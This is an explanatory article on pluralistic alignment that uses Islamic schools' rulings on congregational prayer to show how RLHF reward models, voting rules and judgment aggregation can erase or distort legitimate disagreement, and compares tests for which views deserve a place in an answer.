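# How AI models can represent legitimate disagreement without averaging it away

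## What does it mean to represent a disagreement, and what are the options?

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to design AI systems that serve people with different values and views, instead of fitting the systems to one pooled preference. It is part of AI alignment, the wider work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write answers by training on very large collections of text. People ask these models questions on which courts, professional bodies and religious scholars disagree. Some of these disagreements are legitimate, meaning that more than one position meets the standard for being taken seriously, even if only one is true.

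### One question, several rulings

Observant Muslims pray five times a day. They can pray alone or in congregation, behind a prayer leader called an imam. Is praying in congregation a duty?

The answer depends on the madhhab, or school of Islamic law. Sunni Islam recognises four (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Shia Islam has its own. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions for testing language models on Islamic knowledge, uses this question as an example. It gives the Shafi'i position as a communal obligation, the Maliki as recommended and the Hanbali as an individual obligation.

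Reference works mostly support them. Katz (2013), in *The community at prayer*, reports that Hanafis and Malikis treat congregational prayer as a confirmed sunna, an established practice of the Prophet that falls short of strict obligation. Imami Shia scholars likewise call it desirable. Shafi'is place the obligation on the community as a whole, which meets it when enough adult men take part to make the prayer a visible emblem of Islam. Hanbalis place it on individuals, or at least on individual men. SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Ruling on Performing Prayer in Congregation (Salat Al-Jama’a)?* sets out the same Sunni positions but adds that some Hanafi and Maliki jurists also hold the communal view.

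These rulings cannot be averaged. On the Hanbali view, a man who prays at home without an excuse has sinned, although most Hanbalis hold that his prayer still counts. On the Maliki view, he has missed a practice of great merit. On the Shafi'i view, neither he nor anyone else has failed in a duty if enough of his neighbours went to the mosque. A model that offered "strongly encouraged but not required" as a compromise would be giving the Maliki and Hanafi ruling. The communal obligation is not a midpoint either, because it is a full obligation that falls on the community as a whole rather than on each man.

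Abdelaal and colleagues argue that marking answers right or wrong does not suit Islamic jurisprudence. The Sunni tradition recognises all four schools as equally valid, so a model that answers by one school when the examiner expected another has not made a mistake.

### How human comparisons train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Developers then train it further on good answers that people have written. Writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. So developers usually add another stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

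*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from the PRISM dataset, in which a person compared two models' answers when asked if they knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is wise to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer.

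From many such choices developers build a reward model. This is typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to question x. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the scores to the choices. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

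P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

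The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because unrestrained training would exploit the reward model's faults. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method that Liu and colleagues also cover, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Other newer methods take the feedback from AI systems or from programs that check the answers.

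*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a high reward, in plain language, as meaning that most people think the response is good. This is an example of aggregation, which turns many people's judgements into a single ranking, score or answer. Aggregation works tolerably well for the name of a president but is more awkward for the prayer question. The reward r(x, y) takes the question and the answer as inputs but not the school of the person who chose, and this omission is one way pooling can lose a position.

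### Authority and popularity

A reward model, then, measures something close to popularity among the people who made the comparisons. The schools' rulings, by contrast, are authoritative positions, meaning views held by a person or body that a community recognises as entitled to rule or advise on the matter. If a survey found that most Hanbali men pray at home, that would be a fact about their habits, and the Hanbali ruling would stand until Hanbali jurists revised it.

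The Fatwa Committee of Muis, Singapore's Islamic Religious Council, is a recognised body that issues fatwas, which are formal opinions on points of religious law. Muis' *Explanation by the Fatwa Committee on the Fatwa Friday Prayer before zawal* holds that a mufti, a jurist who issues fatwas, may adopt the opinion of another school of law even when the situation is not dire. Because an authority does not always follow the school it comes from, a model that knew only each school's textbook position could misreport what the recognised body in a given place has decided.

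Secular law also depends on recognition. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, trace the legitimacy of legal rules to procedures that a political community accepts as legitimate. Public opinion alone neither creates a statute nor repeals one. This kind of authority settles who may decide for whom, but a recognised body can still be wrong.

### Disagreements of fact, value and interpretation

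People who disagree may be disagreeing about quite different things, and a model that confuses them will represent the dispute badly.

Some disputes are about facts, and evidence can in principle settle them. For example, a model that named both Zuma and Ramaphosa as South Africa's current president for the sake of balance would be wrong about one of them. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a widely used roadmap for pluralistic alignment, separates out such cases by defining a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer has weaker support, and how much support it should need is a separate question.

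The prayer case also raises a factual question about what the Shafi'i school teaches, and the references conflict. *Salat al-Jama'ah*, a comparison of the four Sunni schools with the Imami Shia school, reports that "most Shafi'is" see no individual or communal obligation, only an emphatic recommendation. Katz, SeekersGuidance, and Abdelaal and colleagues all report a communal obligation, and SeekersGuidance cites classical legal manuals for it. The communal obligation is the better-supported account, though the conflict suggests that Shafi'i jurists have not been unanimous. Reading Shafi'i books can settle the question, so a model that misreports the school's position has made a factual error, whatever one thinks of the ruling.

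Disagreements about values persist even when everyone has the same facts, so more data does little to resolve them. Two residents can agree on how many cars use a street and how long a detour takes, and still disagree about whether quiet matters more than access. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, observes that reasonable communities disagree about what is good and that these disagreements do not reliably converge.

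The schools of Islamic law share their main sources, the Quran and the hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), but draw different rules from them about congregational prayer. In one report, the Prophet says he had thought of burning down the houses of men who stayed away from the prayer. An Arabic legal commentary, *باب صلاة الجماعة والإمامة* ("Chapter on congregational prayer and leading it"), concludes from this that each man has a duty to pray in congregation, at home and when travelling. It notes that those who call the practice a sunna cite a different report, on the merit of praying together. In the version Katz quotes, prayer in congregation is superior to prayer alone by twenty-seven degrees, which naturally implies that both are acceptable. The disagreement is mainly over what the words require, since Sunni Muslims widely accept the collections that carry the first report,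 and Katz describes the merit of group prayer as common ground among all schools.

The same kind of disagreement arises in courts when judges agree on the wording of a statute but differ over whether to follow its letter or its purpose. It is sharper where several legal systems cover one territory. *Complementarity in Social Measurement* (2026) gives the example of a citizen who clears forest on ancestral land for subsistence farming, in a post-colonial state with statutory, customary and religious law. Nobody disputes what the citizen did, but the act falls into different categories under each legal code, so one definite fact can have more than one legal description.

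### The kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving, in one response, all the reasonable answers to a question.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it.

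The term "Overton window" comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In research on how AI models represent disagreement, it means the set of all reasonable answers to a question.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare three kinds of model on one invented question, whether a city should expand car-free streets. An Overton model covers the defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A steerable model receives a condition, such as priority for people with limited mobility, and reasons coherently from it. A distributional model matches the share of the population that holds each position, here 50%, 30% and 20%. Wu and Bodhwani also separate what the model should do with a disagreement from whose judgements count as the reference. An instruction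 to be distributional is incomplete until someone names the population, since a country and an age group within it can have different shares.

Steerable pluralism leaves open who does the steering. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes it as emphasising the user's sovereignty, so that the model becomes a container for whatever values the user brings. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that somebody must decide which perspectives a model may take on, but their definition takes the perspective as given. In their notation, the model's answer is M(x, a), where x is the question and a is the perspective.

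Jurisdictional pluralism, a descriptive label rather than an established technical term, means answering by the rules of whichever authority governs the case. It supplies the missing rule for choosing the perspective a, which depends on a connecting factor rather than on what someone requests. A connecting factor is a fact that ties a case to an authority, such as residence, membership, subject matter or the parties' choice. If a landlord asks a model to apply Texas law to a flat in Lyon, a steerable model does so, while a jurisdictional one answers under French law because the flat is in France.

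For religious practice the two will often coincide, since the connecting factor is usually the person's own membership of a school. Other facts, such as sex, can also matter, so a Hanbali woman and her brother may need different answers. The Arabic commentary places the individual duty on men, and Katz (2013) notes in *Women and prayer* that classical Islamic law distinguished in several ways between the ideal prayer practices of men and women.

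Kolt and colleagues list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates for choosing the connecting factor, but who gets to choose is an open question. The possible factors they list include where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the people affected by its actions live. A chatbot may also apply a factor by default, without anyone having chosen it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit that used matched questions in English and Chinese with no stated jurisdiction, warns about models that treat the user's language as a stand-in for the user's legal system. Someone in Canada who writes in Chinese could then receive fluent, official-sounding guidance for the wrong country.

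Three of these approaches (Overton, distributional and jurisdictional) are competing general policies for handling disagreement. Suppose a Muslim asks a model, "Do I have to pray the five daily prayers in congregation?" For the distributional reply, suppose also that 60% of the chosen population would say praying in congregation is recommended, 25% that it is a communal obligation and 15% that it is an individual obligation (these figures are invented).

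| Approach | What the model would say |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Hanafis, Malikis and Imami Shia recommend it, Shafi'is make it a duty of the community, and Hanbalis make it a duty of each man." |
| Distributional | "It is recommended" in 60 conversations out of 100, "it is a communal obligation" in 25, and "it is an individual obligation" in 15. |
| Jurisdictional | "You follow the Maliki school, so it is a confirmed sunna and not a strict obligation." |

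## How does averaging erase a legitimate position?

A reward model has no record of who made each choice, so when a Hanbali and a Maliki compare answers about congregational prayer, each judging correctly by their own school, their choices push the same scores in opposite directions. How much of each ruling remains depends on how training combines those choices, and in several common cases one ruling almost disappears.

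### From 60% to nearly always

Suppose answer A calls congregational prayer recommended and answer B calls it a duty of each man. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the gap between the scores that best fits these choices is the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

At this point no information is lost, because putting 0.41 back into the formula gives 60% again. The minority answer disappears when developers train the language model to get high scores. A model that always gives A scores 0.41 more per answer than one that always gives B, and a model that mixes them scores somewhere in between, so the best policy is to give A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reach the same result with a split of only 51% to 49%. They call the complete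 loss of a minority answer preference collapse, and they stress that even a flawless reward model does not prevent it.

Developers do not usually train without restraint. With the penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier version, the best-scoring model satisfies

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. In this example a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. A weight of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. The table gives the share of replies in which the trained model would give A, for three different starting points.

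| Penalty weight β | Earlier model gave A 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The true split appears only in the cell where the weight is exactly 1 and the earlier model has no leaning. Earlier models with no leaning are rare. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the models very often gave nearly all the probability to one answer. They suspect that differences in length are partly to blame, since each added word makes a text less probable. The majority answer can also lose out. In the top left cell, the answer that 60% of raters prefer appears in 14% of replies.

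Developers often discard disagreement among raters before they train the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects keep only the majority vote on each pair of responses and treat the minority votes as noise. A three-to-two split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, found that this practice produces classifiers that are overconfident on contested posts. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and it only hypothesizes that the result extends to reward models. A two-to-one split can also mean that one rater misread the post, rather than that the raters disagreed about it.

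Asking for a single winner also hides the fact that a person may find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either year can be right depending on which history the speaker has in mind. The team asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 locally relevant prompts, with three answers per prompt and three judges for each. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more judges accepted at least two of the answers, so picking one winner would have discarded an acceptable answer.

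The 79% figure shows only that people are willing to accept more than one answer. The participants accepted 65% of everything they rated, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The participants' written reasons are the evidence that the discarded answers reflected coherent local outlooks.

### A winner that hardly anyone chose

With three or more answers, pooling can also promote an answer that few people hold. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this by hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. The rater's school of law, income, mood and reading of the instructions are all hidden context if the dataset leaves them out.

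They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it.

Suppose the prayer example has a vague third answer, C, which gives neither ruling: "Praying together matters a great deal in Islam, so attend when you can." Suppose also that the raters divide as follows.

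| Share of raters | First choice (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | C | B |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | A | B |

A averages 0.45 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.0, and B averages 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. C averages 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.1 and wins, although only 10% of raters put it first.

The reward model produces the same ranking without counting points. When it fits the data as well as it can, its predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. Here C beats A in 55% of comparisons and B in 55%, an average of 55%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for C, 0 for A and −0.13 for B. These scores predict that C beats A 53% of the time and B 57% of the time, which also averages 55%. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

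Optimisation enlarges these tiny gaps. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the earlier model gave each answer a third of the time, the trained model would give C in 75% of replies and A in 20%. It would give B, the individual duty, in only 5%, although 45% of raters prefer it to anything else.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, so changing one answer's score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that simple reward models of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The Borda count therefore indicates how pooling tends to behave, but real systems can do worse.

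The result also depends on which answers are offered. Suppose developers add a clumsier paraphrase of B, which every rater places directly below B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place, B now averages 1.9, C 1.65 and A 1.55, so B wins even though no rater has changed their mind about prayer. Language models produce many paraphrases, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the learned scores can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the sample.

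Rankings also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. In an invented example, mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each. The average benefit is 1.2 units, but mentioning the grant still loses the comparison by 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone. They add that a system that gave way to whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

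Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the shares in the table were 48%, 42% and 10%, C would still win, with 1.10 to A's 1.06. But if some of A's supporters, making up 10% of all raters, pretended to rank C last, C would fall to 1.00 and A would win.

### The case for the compromise

C has a good claim to win. It beats both A and B head to head, by 55% to 45% each time, and no rater puts it last. If a mosque had room for one sentence on a notice, C would be a fair choice, and supporters of A and B would each have reason to prefer it to the other's ruling. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, though they also note the old complaint that the rule favors bland options.

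This defence does not cover every case. If 60% of raters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count by an average of 1.4 points to 1.2 per rater, although a clear majority prefers A to every alternative.

Pooling is easier to defend when the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context shifts the value of every answer in the same random way, a reward model generally ranks the answers by their average value. The errors of tired or careless raters largely cancel out. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, likewise object only to the loss of relevant disagreement. They distinguish majority voting, which can exclude a minority's judgement, from averaging, which weakens its influence.

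Followers of two schools of law are not making random errors, however. C may be fair to put on the notice, but it misrepresents the raters' views, since 90% of them prefer a definite ruling. A person who asks what Islamic law requires wants to know what those views are.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting separately on connected questions creates a different problem, because the results may be inconsistent. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed this in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes up their example, in which a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

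| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities find that there was a contract, that it was breached, and that the defendant is not liable, even though a contract and a breach together make the defendant liable. The defendant wins if the court votes on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, against the opinion of two of the three judges. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, since it can arise in any group that reasons its way to a shared view.

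In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the cost is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

A cleverer voting rule would not help. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions can meet these conditions together:

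- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of judgements that individually rational people might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it does not matter who holds which judgement.
- **Systematicity:** the rule treats every proposition alike, so the same pattern of support brings the same result.
- **Rational output:** the group's judgements are complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

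The proof for three judges is short. In the table, two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there was not both a contract and a breach". Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two judges accept a proposition, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which proposition they accept, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "there was both a contract and a breach", which implies that there was a contract, but the court has already rejected that proposition.

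The result means that a developer who wants coherent answers from pooled judgements has to give something up. It does not prove that a chatbot will contradict itself, because a reward model need not treat all propositions alike. To stay coherent, the group can vote only on the premises, which abandons systematicity. It can require more than a two-thirds majority on each of the three questions, but for three judges that means unanimity, and the court in the table then decides nothing. It can also let one person or body decide, which abandons anonymity. Dietrich and List later proved a related theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* sets out. Their theorem replaces anonymity and systematicity with weaker conditions: the group's view on each proposition depends only on members' views of that proposition, and the group accepts whatever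 everyone accepts. On sufficiently connected questions, the only coherent rules that meet these conditions copy one fixed member.

The parts of a legal position depend on each other. For example, a legal school's ruling on prayer depends on how it reads particular reports and on its rules for weighing them. A model that took the most popular view on each of these points separately could assemble a doctrine that no school teaches.

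### Who rates, and how developers combine the ratings

The examples so far use invented numbers, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, an AAAI-26 paper by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, tested with real raters how much these choices matter. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response disagreed in 85% of cases.

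Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. These effects are small but statistically significant. People within each group also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained only on women's ratings, for example,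 would still average different views.

How the ratings were combined had larger effects. The figures below are changes in toxicity compared with a model without such training, so a more negative number is a bigger reduction.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
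| Took the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Finer rating scales also produced larger reductions: 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with yes or no.

Averaging did almost as well as keeping everything, which weakens any claim that averaging itself is the problem. This is probably because one person's strong objection still shifts an average of five-point ratings, whereas a majority vote discards it. Training only on unanimous cases did poorly at least partly because dropping every disputed response leaves little to train on. The experiment also measured toxicity using scores from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The results show that dissenting ratings contain useful information, but the experiment did not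 test whether a trained model can still state the dissenters' position.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Several research groups have tried to fix the pipeline. Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty to reward the language model for spreading its answers, aiming to reproduce the reward model's shares, 60% and 40% in the first example. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish. A second, which applies the new penalty only to text that is plausible under the earlier model, reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. But this method relies on the reward model's scores, which can misrepresent the raters' first choices. In the three-answer example, matching the scores perfectly would give C in 38% of replies, A in 33% and B in 29%, although only 10% of raters ranked C first, while 45% chose A and 45% chose B.

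Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for the mix of answers that holds up best against any other mix in direct comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that it spreads its answers when majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When one answer beats all the others, the method gives that answer every time. It would therefore always choose A in the 60/40 case and C in the three-answer case, and would preserve disagreement only when no answer beats all the others.

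Siththaranjan and colleagues instead replace the single score with a range of scores for each answer. They tried this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop showed that an unrecorded factor was dividing the raters. The team then judged each answer by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of this more cautious method.

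That kind of caution suits safety but would work poorly for the schools of law. Many raters dislike A and many dislike B, so both answers would have wide ranges with low bottom ends, and the vague answer C would gain an advantage.

Other designs keep several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds a weighted set of models whose combined votes match the share of raters who preferred each answer. Three models with weights of 45%, 45% and 10% would reproduce every comparison in the example and keep the two rulings separate. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared components and blends them differently for each rater. Developers can then assemble a jury from these individual blends.

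All of these depend on what the dataset recorded. If each rater makes one comparison and the results split evenly, the data cannot show whether everyone was indifferent or two camps were firmly opposed. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels because comparisons alone do not determine both the centre and the width of a range of scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that datasets often lack the raters' identity or type. Without that information, even a reward model that detects two camps cannot identify one of them as following the Hanbali school.

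## Which disagreements are legitimate, and who decides?

Some of the newer reward models can model the Hanbali and Maliki raters separately, but this does not show which views deserve a place in an answer. A dataset can also contain a group of raters who believe the Earth is flat. Somebody has to decide which disagreements are legitimate, and who decides depends on the test used.

Sorensen and colleagues propose a test with two levels, correct and reasonable. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if almost everyone accepts it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may keep some of these answers out of the Overton window for other reasons, such as safety.

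### When evidence and popularity come apart

Both definitions use popularity as a substitute for evidence, but a popular view can contradict the evidence. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of US adults said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Fossils, genetics and comparative anatomy all contradict this, but 37% is a large part of the population, so the view counts as reasonable under both definitions.

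The opposite also happens. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, pointing to matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when studies of the ocean floor supported it. Before then, the evidence alone made drift a reasonable answer. But the belief that continents stay put had nearly universal support, which would have made it correct under the first definition.

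The creationism example also shows that the two levels can overlap. Evolution counts as correct because biologists have verified it, but creationism, which contradicts it, still counts as reasonable because so many people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind questions with no single established answer, so a developer could look for a correct answer first and stop there if one exists. That would exclude creationism, but it wouldn't resolve questions where the evidence is strong but not conclusive. Many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have mostly found no such effect. Unless a developer treats those trials as conclusive, the belief stays in the window because so many parents hold it.

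In a passage translated in *Islamic Legal Thought* (Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky, 2013), al-Ghazālī, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1111, argues against trusting an authority because the majority does. The truth may be obscure, he writes, and only a few people may have the experience, time, talent and freedom from distraction to grasp it. He adds that the Prophet had very few followers at first.

### Two other tests

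In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls listed the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary difficulties that lead careful and sincere people to different conclusions. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, so hard cases call for interpretation. People's experiences affect how they weigh evidence and values. Different kinds of considerations often support each side, and no society has room for every value. Rawls left out disagreements that come from self-interest, prejudice or mistakes in reasoning.

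Rawls wanted to explain why citizens should not use state power to suppress each other's reasonable outlooks. Developers who used his list as a test would ask whether someone who knew the relevant facts and thought carefully about them could still hold the view.

Another option is to accept the disagreements that a tradition itself recognizes as legitimate. Al-Ghazālī, in *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, divides ijtihad, a jurist's own effort to work out a ruling, into three elements: the effort, the person who makes it (the mujtahid) and the matter it concerns. Jurists need a method because, as Hallaq explains, the Quran and the Prophet's example state only some rulings outright, and jurists have to reason from indications to reach the rest. On this test, a view is legitimate if a qualified person reached it by an accepted method, on a matter that the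 sources leave open. For example, Muslim jurists treat whether Muslims must pray together as open, but not whether they must pray five times a day.

The table applies all four tests to a view on a settled scientific question, a view in a moral dispute and a religious ruling.

| Test | "God created humans in their present form" | "Assisted dying should be legal" | "Each man must pray in congregation" |
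|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fails | Evidence can show what a law would do, but not whether to pass it | Passes if reports about the Prophet count as evidence |
| Popularity | Passes in the United States | Passes in many countries | Depends on the population; probably fails in Indonesia, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school |
| Burdens of judgement | Fails, with some difficulty | Passes | Passes among people who accept the sources |
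| Recognition by a tradition | Fails among biologists, passes in some churches | Each tradition has its own answer | Passes |

Creationism is a difficult case because Rawls counts life experience among the burdens of judgment, and a person brought up in a creationist church interprets fossils in light of that upbringing. To address this, Rawls asks citizens to rely on the methods and conclusions of science when they argue about basic political questions, provided that these are not controversial. Someone then has to decide which scientific conclusions are controversial. His test may also be too generous with religious rulings, because a thoughtful amateur could read the reports about the Prophet carefully and reach a ruling that no jurist has ever taught.

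Counting only views that a tradition recognizes would exclude amateurs, but developers would have to decide which authorities count on which subjects. A church can say what its members should believe about creation, but that doesn't make it an authority on the age of a fossil. The test is also of little help with assisted dying, because a bishop and a medical association have authority only over their own members, and many people who belong to neither group have views that deserve a hearing.

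Scholars can disagree about who is qualified. Al-Ghazālī wrote in an early work that Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, was not a mujtahid (a jurist qualified to derive law independently), because his Arabic was poor. Arabi and colleagues report that al-Ghazālī later wrote about him with respect. Rulers can also influence which views count as legitimate. In 1265 Sultan Baybars of Egypt appointed a chief judge from each of the four Sunni schools, which gave all four official standing.

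None of these tests does well on all three questions, so it makes sense to choose the test by the kind of dispute. Evidence suits disputes of fact, the burdens of judgement suit disputes about values, and recognition suits rulings within a tradition. Scientists, rather than a surveyed population, then decide which disagreements about facts are legitimate, and jurists decide which disagreements about rulings are. No group is the obvious one to decide for disputes about values, and in practice the developer does.

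### False balance

If developers let too many views into the window, a model can create false balance, presenting two sides as more evenly matched than the evidence warrants. Sorensen and colleagues name this as a risk of Overton pluralism and cite two studies of news reporting. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the relevant articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it, although scientists were far less divided. Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that people who read the two sides presented as equals underestimated how much scientists agreed, and that a statement about the weight of the evidence reduced this effect.

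As a similar remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models state how much support or certainty each answer has. They noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

A model also has to state the right kind of support for each view. For a scientific question, that is the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts. For a moral question, a poll can show how common a view is, but not how good it is. For a religious ruling, the model should give its standing within its own school. It could say, for example, that Hanafi jurists mostly treat congregational prayer as a confirmed sunna, though some call it a communal obligation. If it instead gave the percentage of Muslims who agree, users might take the figure as a measure of truth, which is the mistake al-Ghazālī described.

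### Does a legitimate disagreement need more than one true answer?

A person can call a disagreement legitimate and still think one side is wrong. Rawls's burdens of judgment explain why sincere people disagree even if there is one right answer. Scholars of the Talmud, the main record of rabbinic argument about Jewish religious law (halakhah), have argued about whether the ancient rabbis went further and believed that several answers could be right. The Talmud exists in a Palestinian version and a later Babylonian one.

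In *Right Answers Revisited*, Hidary distinguishes practical pluralism from theoretical pluralism. Practical pluralism means that the law allows people to choose between different courses of action. Theoretical pluralism means that several answers fit the legal system's own standards equally well, even if the law has to settle on one of them. Scholars disagree about whether practical pluralism is evidence of theoretical pluralism.

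The dispute concerns five passages in the Babylonian Talmud that share the formula that whoever acts according to either of two opposing views has acted properly. One is about which shoe to put on first, and another is about how late a person may say the afternoon prayer. In a third, rabbis disagree about whether a lender's children can collect a debt if the borrower died before the lender, and the judge may rule either way. Hanina Ben-Menahem argued in 1987 that when a judge is free to choose between incompatible rules, no single answer is correct.

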